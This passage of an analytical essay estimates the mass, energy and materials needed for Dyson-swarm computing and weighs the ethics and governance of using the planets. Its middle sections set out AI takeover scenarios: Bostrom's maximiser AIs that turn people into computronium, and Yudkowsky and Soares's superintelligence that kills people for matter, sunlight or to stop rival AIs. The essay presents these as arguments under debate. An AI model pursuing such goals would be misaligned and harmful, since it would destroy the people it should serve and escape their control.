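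The radiators are the less certain part of this estimate. Electronics in a vacuum can't lose heat to air, so they have to radiate it. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) reports that a conference speaker called orbiting servers "little volcanoes". The radiators on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought expects much better ones because they could be made of carbon fibre and run warmer, but nobody has used such radiators in space on the necessary scale.

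The table shows how much hardware it would take to use 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the Sun's total output. The last two rows are rough illustrations. One is for hardware 100 times lighter than the HPE rack, and the other counts only the silicon in the processors and memory, a few grams of which use more than a kilowatt.

| Hardware | Kilograms per watt | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| Rack, solar panels and radiators | 0.023–0.035 | 1.4–2.2 Earths |
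| Rack alone | 0.011 | 0.7 Earths |
| Trays alone | 0.005 | 0.3 Earths |
| 100 times lighter than the rack | 0.00011 | 0.6 Moons |
| Silicon alone | about 0.000003 | half the asteroid belt |

With today's hardware, computers that used all the Sun's power would weigh about as much as the Earth. Solar panels turn only about a fifth of the sunlight they catch into electricity, so a swarm of panels that caught all the sunlight would power only a fifth as many computers. The computers, panels and radiators together would weigh between 0.3 and 0.45 Earths. If engineers made everything ten times lighter, Mercury would contain enough matter to build them.

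Nobody could build the heavy version anyway, because they would run out of some elements. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the wider consequences of advanced AI, put the copper content of the Earth's crust at about 0.006%. If the whole planet had that concentration, and copper made up a tenth of a rack's weight, racks that used the Sun's whole output would need about 1,200 times as much copper as the Earth contains. Engineers would have to redesign the hardware around common elements, and would probably make it much lighter too.

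Energy would probably run out before matter. The four rocky planets together have about twice the Earth's mass, several times what even today's hardware would need to use all the electricity from a complete swarm. This weakens the case for taking the Earth apart, even for someone who wanted as much solar-powered computing as possible.

Matter could still become scarcer than energy. Reversible computers would need more hardware and less power, and stored data takes up matter but uses hardly any energy. An economy could also get more power than the Sun provides by fusing hydrogen from Jupiter, and would then need more computers to use it. So we can't rule out that somebody would eventually want the Earth's material, though they would look elsewhere first.

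### What the computing would be for

Most spending today goes to things other than computation. People want food, homes, travel and each other's company, and a person can use only so much software. If its owners wanted physical things, a Dyson swarm might power factories and habitats, with computers as a small part of the whole.

In Restrepo's growth model, output eventually grows in proportion to computation. But his measure of computation includes the energy used for physical work, so the model doesn't imply that most of the hardware would be computers. For example, a robot that builds houses would use some of its energy to process information and some to lift bricks.

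The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a moral reason to want enormous amounts of computing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he assumes that a computer can run a human mind and that the mind's experiences would be as real as ours. He cites Bradbury's estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. If each mind needs 10^17 operations a second, such a computer could run 10^25 minds. The supercluster of galaxies around us contains about 10^13 stars, enough for 10^38 minds at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second we delay settling the supercluster loses about 10^29 possible lives. Bostrom's most cautious figure, which counts only biological people, is 10^14 lives a second.

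To reach Bradbury's estimate with the Sun's power, computers would need to be only about a thousand times as efficient as today's AI servers, and each operation would still use more than 100,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit. Bostrom's moral assumptions are harder to defend. He counts a life that is never created as a loss comparable to the death of an existing person. Many philosophers reject this, and think we have strong reasons to make people happy but little or no reason to create more people because they would be happy.

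Nobody knows whether computers can have experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to build vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing on whether any of them are sentient. A solar system full of them would contain nothing that Bostrom values if they aren't sentient, and if they are, their lives could be bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare that danger to factory farming, in which breeders have shaped chickens for their owners' profit.

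Bostrom argues that avoiding extinction matters more than building Dyson swarms quickly. The resources would last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a small share of them, while extinction would lose them all. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who accepts his ethics therefore has good reason to slow down if fast growth is dangerous.

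His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives another reason to expect computers everywhere, one that doesn't depend on anyone valuing digital minds. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. More computing power gives it a better chance of success, so it turns the solar system, including the people in it, into computronium (matter arranged for computing). Even an AI that had found a proof might build more computers to check it for mistakes.

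Computing is useful for almost any goal, as Bostrom argues, but most goals also need other things. In his better-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips and the factories that make them. It would need computers to plan and run the factories, but beyond some point another computer would add less than another factory. The prediction that planets would become mostly computers therefore also requires that the owners value computation itself or have a problem that more computation always helps solve.

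### What it would cost to spare the Earth

People who control their machines would have a reason to leave the Earth alone, because they live on it. But they might still ruin it by accident, since each country would gain from its own power stations while the waste heat warmed the whole planet.

The danger is greater if people lose control of the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would develop persistent goals of their own, only loosely connected to what their developers trained them to do. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about such systems for over 20 years.) They think a superintelligence would easily win a conflict with humanity. Even if it were only indifferent to people, they argue, it would use the Earth's matter and sunlight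 for its own goals, and people would die because they need both.

Critics reply that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. The Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give two-billionths, about four times too much.) If a machine civilization could use the rest, even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

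Leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up somewhat more of the Sun's light than that fraction suggests. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need a gap wide enough for the whole Sun to be visible from the Earth. This gap would let through about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light, though collectors farther out could catch what missed the Earth. The swarm would also turn the light it used into heat. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much energy from the swarm as it does from the Sun today. Combined with normal sunlight through the gap, this would warm the planet by about 70°C before feedbacks. The swarm's radiators would therefore have to face away from the Earth, or something would have to shade the planet.

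Sparing the Earth's matter would mean giving up a much larger share, since the Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. This would matter little if growth used up the available sunlight before the rock, but it would matter a lot to a superintelligence that needed rock more than power. A superintelligence would also start out on the Earth, where the factories already are, so avoiding harm to people could slow its first few doublings, when it would have far less than the Sun's full power.

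Yudkowsky answered the argument about sunlight in a September 2024 essay. He compared the superintelligence to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but a stranger can't get it from him just by asking. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence that doesn't care about people at all would likewise have no reason to give up even a little sunlight for them.

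This answer works against anyone who argues only that the AI would give up little by sparing us, but many critics make a different argument. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in online discussions with Soares in 2023 that AI systems might well care about people a little. They learn from human writing, and people often give some weight to the wishes of others who have no power over them. Arnault may ignore a stranger's letter, but many rich people give away far more than half a billionth of their wealth. If a little concern for people would be enough, Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that the AI would have none, or that its concern would take a form that didn't help us.

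He and Soares do offer such reasons. They argue that training doesn't reliably give a machine the values its developers want, and that it could fail to produce kindness in many ways. An AI might care slightly about something resembling people, and prefer to keep brain scans or breed more convenient creatures. It might also kill people because they could build a rival AI, in which case it would be irrelevant how little sunlight the Earth needs. Nobody has evidence about a superintelligence's values, so the size of the Sun can't settle this dispute. The Earth's small share of sunlight makes survival more likely only if the AI has some real concern for people.

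### Whether trade would protect people

Some economists would expect a superintelligence to trade with people instead of destroying them. By the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively best at making. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, pointed out in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that people might well trade with ants if they could talk to them, since ants could clean pipes or carry things in narrow spaces. AI systems will be able to talk to us, so the way we treat ants is a poor guide to how they would treat us.

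A superintelligence would gain very little from trade, however. Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes some of everything itself, and its own costs set the prices. In his model, workers earn the value of the computing their work saves. He expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but his model leaves out farmland and sunlight, which people and computers would have to compete for.

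We can estimate the effect if they did compete. With computers as efficient as Bradbury's estimate implies, matching a brain would take about 4 watts of sunlight if the brain does 10^16 operations a second, and about 400 watts if it does 10^18. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops turn at most about 1% of sunlight into food energy over a year, so growing that food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. If a person's work were worth only the sunlight a computer would need to do it, it would pay for less than a twentieth of what they eat. People might live comfortably if they owned land or shares in the machines, but they could not rely on selling their labour.

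Survival would then depend on property rights. Robin Hanson has argued that machines would need laws to deal with one another, and might respect human property because taking it would weaken laws they rely on themselves. The argument has some merit, since governments and firms often honour old debts for similar reasons. But history has many counterexamples. European states enforced property rights among their own citizens while taking land from people in the Americas and elsewhere, and their legal systems didn't collapse.

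### Who would own the planets

Even if people stay in control, someone has to decide what may be done to the other planets. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or another planet as territory, but it is unclear on whether a company may dig up part of one and sell it. A 2015 American law allows citizens to own the materials they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and several other countries have similar laws. These rules were not written for an industry that could use up a whole planet.

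MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that one country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. They compare this to Russia's expansion from the mid-1500s to 1900, when its territory grew about 50-fold, helped by better military technology. Space offers a far larger gain, since by their figures, capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of it into useful work would provide over a billion times the energy people use today. The leader wouldn't have to attack anyone or make them poorer to get it. It would also have an advantage over rivals, which would still have to launch their equipment out of the Earth's gravity.

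The race could also favour the least careful countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that strict rules on safety, the environment or the treatment of digital minds might slow a country's growth. Countries with such rules would then have to relax them or fall behind. This makes it harder for a satisfied majority to leave the planets alone, because owners who hold back leave more for those who don't.

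Rules limiting what anyone may take could remove some of this pressure. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that people should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because it leaves three doublings before everything is gone. At 3.5% annual growth, three doublings take about 60 years, which they thought would give people time to change course. If industry doubled every year, the same rule would leave only three years.

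Such a rule would need strong enforcement, but it might not restrict industry much. An eighth of the rocky planets' mass is about a quarter of the Earth's, which would be more than enough for a complete swarm if the hardware weighed just half as much as today's. Countries might also agree on a limit more easily while nobody knows who will lead, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to negotiate before any large industry exists in space. If a power grab clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene, and they would have to do so before the leader became too strong for them to stop.
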